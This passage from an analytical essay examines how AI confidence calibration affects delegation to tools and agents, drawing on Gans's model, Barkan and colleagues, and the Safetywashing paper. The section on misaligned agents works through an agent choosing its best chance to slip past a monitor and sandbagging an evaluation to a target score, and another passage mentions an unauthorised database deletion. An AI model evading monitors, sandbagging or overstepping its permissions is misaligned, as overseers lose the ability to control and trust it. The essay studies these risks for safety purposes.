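and doing without it pays zero. The break-even error, q, is lower when mistakes do more harm or are harder to check. The results depend only on R, which is q divided by the tool's average error. Someone who can't see where the tool is weak should use it for everything if R is at least 1, and for nothing otherwise. Someone who sees the expected error of each task uses the tool only where that error is below q. Gans's formulas give these values.

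| R | Tasks given to the tool, blind user | Payoff per task, blind user | Tasks given to the tool, sighted user | Payoff per task, sighted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0 | 35% | 0.18 |
| 1 | All | 0 | 61% | 0.34 |
| 2 | All | 0.50 | 88% | 0.55 |
| 4 | All | 0.75 | 99% | 0.75 |

In this model, scaling means giving the tool more known tasks, and doubling their number doubles R. Raising R from 0.5 to 1 gains a blind user nothing but gains a sighted user 0.16. Scale and calibration are therefore complements below the threshold for blind use, because the extra capability helps only a user who can tell which tasks the tool knows. Above the threshold, they are substitutes. Raising R from 1 to 2 gains the blind user 0.50 and the sighted user only 0.22, because she was already avoiding many of the tasks on which the larger tool improves.

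Gans concludes that calibration is most valuable where stakes are high or the tool knows little. That is true for someone who would otherwise rely on the tool for everything. Someone who would otherwise refuse it gains less as R falls, because fewer tasks are worth giving to the tool. For someone who would otherwise choose the better of blind use and refusal, knowing where the tool is weak is most valuable when R is 1, where blind use breaks even.

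Gans describes his sighted user as perfectly calibrated, but her advantage comes from discrimination, the ability to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. He notes that this advantage shrinks towards zero as the signal gets noisier.

#### Extending the model to agents

In Gans's model, the user decides task by task whether to rely on the tool. Gans mentions sending low-confidence cases to a human as one way to use a good signal. He doesn't compare advisors with agents, so applying his model to that comparison extends his argument.

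Seeing a model's weak spots helps more in whichever use is closer to the point where blind reliance breaks even. Suppose R is 2 when a model gives advice, because the reader catches some of its mistakes. If mistakes do twice as much harm when nobody reviews them, R is 1 when the same model works as an agent. Seeing the weak spots adds 0.05 per task for the advisor and 0.34 for the agent, assuming that a perfect result is worth the same for both. If the reader faces the higher stakes, as the woman with the painkiller may, the figures are reversed.

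That point could also move from one use to the other. If unreviewed work requires more reliability than advice, improving models will reach the threshold for advice first. Better calibration would therefore help mainly advisors at first and mainly agents later.

The model also suggests that better confidence estimates would lead people to delegate more in some cases and less in others. An engineer who had delegated none of a kind of work because R was 0.5 would hand over 35% of it, and one who had delegated all of it at an R of 2 would take back 12%.

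Better calibration might also make delegation grow faster. Gans shows that someone who avoids tasks an old version did badly may never learn that a new version does them well, because she never tries it on them. He suggests that confidence signals could partly replace slow learning from experience. An engineer might then give an agent new kinds of work soon after an upgrade instead of waiting for an accidental success. But if the signals were overconfident, she would expand its work just as quickly and get worse results.

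### Agents that hand control back

People who want humans to keep making decisions might still support better calibration for agents. They could argue that companies are going to use agents anyway, and that a calibrated agent stops or asks for help when it is likely to fail. A person then takes over the cases that most need one. Yona and colleagues make the related point that a model that expresses doubt invites users to verify the answer, look for other sources or use their own judgement.

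The protection could be large. In the earlier example of 100 software faults, passing the harder half to an engineer cut the agent's expected errors from 30 to 2.5.

Calibration returns control to people in this comparison only because the engineer had already given the agent all hundred faults. Suppose she had instead kept it switched off because it lost more than it gained. Once its confidence becomes reliable, she has good reason to switch it on, and fifty patches then go into use without anyone reading them. She is better off under the threshold rule, but people now make fewer of the decisions.

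A person may also need to step in when an agent is likely to succeed. For example, an agent may be 99% sure, and correct, that it can delete a database, but have no authorisation to do so. A harness that escalates to a person only when failure is likely would allow the deletion. Protecting people therefore also requires permissions and limits that apply however confident the agent is.

### Self-knowledge in a misused or misaligned agent

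Well-calibrated confidence could help a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users don't share, work against them. It could also help an agent carry out a criminal's instructions. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which one failed action can reveal the attacker. An agent that can predict its failures has more potential for misuse because it can skip the attempts that would expose it.

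Suppose an agent gets ten opportunities to slip something past a monitor. One has a 97% chance of success and the other nine have a 30% chance each. If the agent can't tell them apart and tries one at random, it has a 63% chance of failing. If it can identify the best opportunity and waits for it, its chance of failing drops to 3%, even though it is no better at evading the monitor.

Barkan and colleagues see the same danger when an agent tries to acquire resources or escape oversight, since failure there would also have serious consequences. They also discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, it has to know which questions it can answer. Suppose it can solve 70 questions out of 100, thinks it can solve 90 including those 70, and wants to score 60. It tries to answer 60 of the 90 and fails the rest of the test on purpose.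 Because it gets some of the 60 wrong, it scores about 47. Barkan and colleagues expect that overconfident models would score far enough below their targets for evaluators to notice.

They conclude that poor self-knowledge limited several of these risks in the models they tested in 2025, but that calibration could improve quickly. They recommend testing whether models can predict their success at dangerous tasks, such as writing code that gets past a monitor. The contract experiment gives some reason for concern, since several models learned to take fewer losing risks after a few failures.

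How much this should worry developers depends on whether they improve the model's stated confidence or the internal signal behind it. If a model already has a good internal signal of how likely it is to be right, training it to state that signal gives its overseers new information and may add little to what the agent can act on. Improving the signal itself would help an agent decide when to act, whatever its aims, and a misaligned agent could still lie about its confidence. The concern applies mainly to autonomous agents, although a criminal who asked a chatbot for advice could also use its calibrated confidence to decide which suggestions to try.

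### Whether calibration can improve without general capability

A developer who wants calibration for safety might hope to get it without making her models more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether various safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

For calibration, they correlated models' accuracy with the Brier score and root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, both computed from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. RMS calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root. A correlation of 1 with either measure would mean that more accurate models always scored better on that measure.

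| Models and test | Accuracy and calibration error | Accuracy and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU exam questions | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Models before chat training, same questions | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.99 |

The two measures lead to opposite conclusions because the Brier score includes the refinement term, which usually shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. Another is right 90% of the time and always states 100%. Its calibration error and Brier score are both 0.10, so it has a much better Brier score than the first model despite being overconfident.

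Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models. That makes sense for separating calibration from accuracy, but the metric leaves out discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Both a person reading a model's advice and the software running an agent need that information. The low correlations show that calibration is separable from capability, but they don't establish whether discrimination is too.

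In the newer *Confidence Bench* results, however, the more accurate of the fifteen models were usually better calibrated too. The rank correlation with accuracy works out at 0.91 for the Brier score and 0.81 for ECE. One likely reason is that these models stated their confidence in writing, and a model that gets more questions wrong without lowering its stated confidence will have a larger ECE. The correlation falls to 0.59 when models are scored on how much their Brier score improves on always stating their overall accuracy as their confidence, which gives less automatic credit for being right. Five of the fifteen entries are versions of GPT-5, so none of these figures is precise.

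The split between calibration and discrimination is clearer in agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that calibration improved markedly across model generations. But on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search, discrimination mostly stagnated or got worse. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better without getting better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Barkan and colleagues likewise found a trend of improving discrimination only in Claude models. An engineer who waits for more capable models may therefore get agents that estimate their average success rate accurately but give her little warning that a particular patch will fail.

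Comparisons between models can't show whether a developer could improve calibration alone, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. Training experiments are better evidence. The reward that Damani and colleagues used improved calibration and discrimination on the original task without making the model's answers more accurate.

An agent can become more useful without becoming more accurate. Several models in the contract experiment earned more mainly by turning down more work, and Gans's sighted user relies on a tool she would otherwise refuse, although its abilities haven't changed. A developer could therefore greatly increase the amount of work that people hand to agents by improving calibration, even if no accuracy benchmark score changed.
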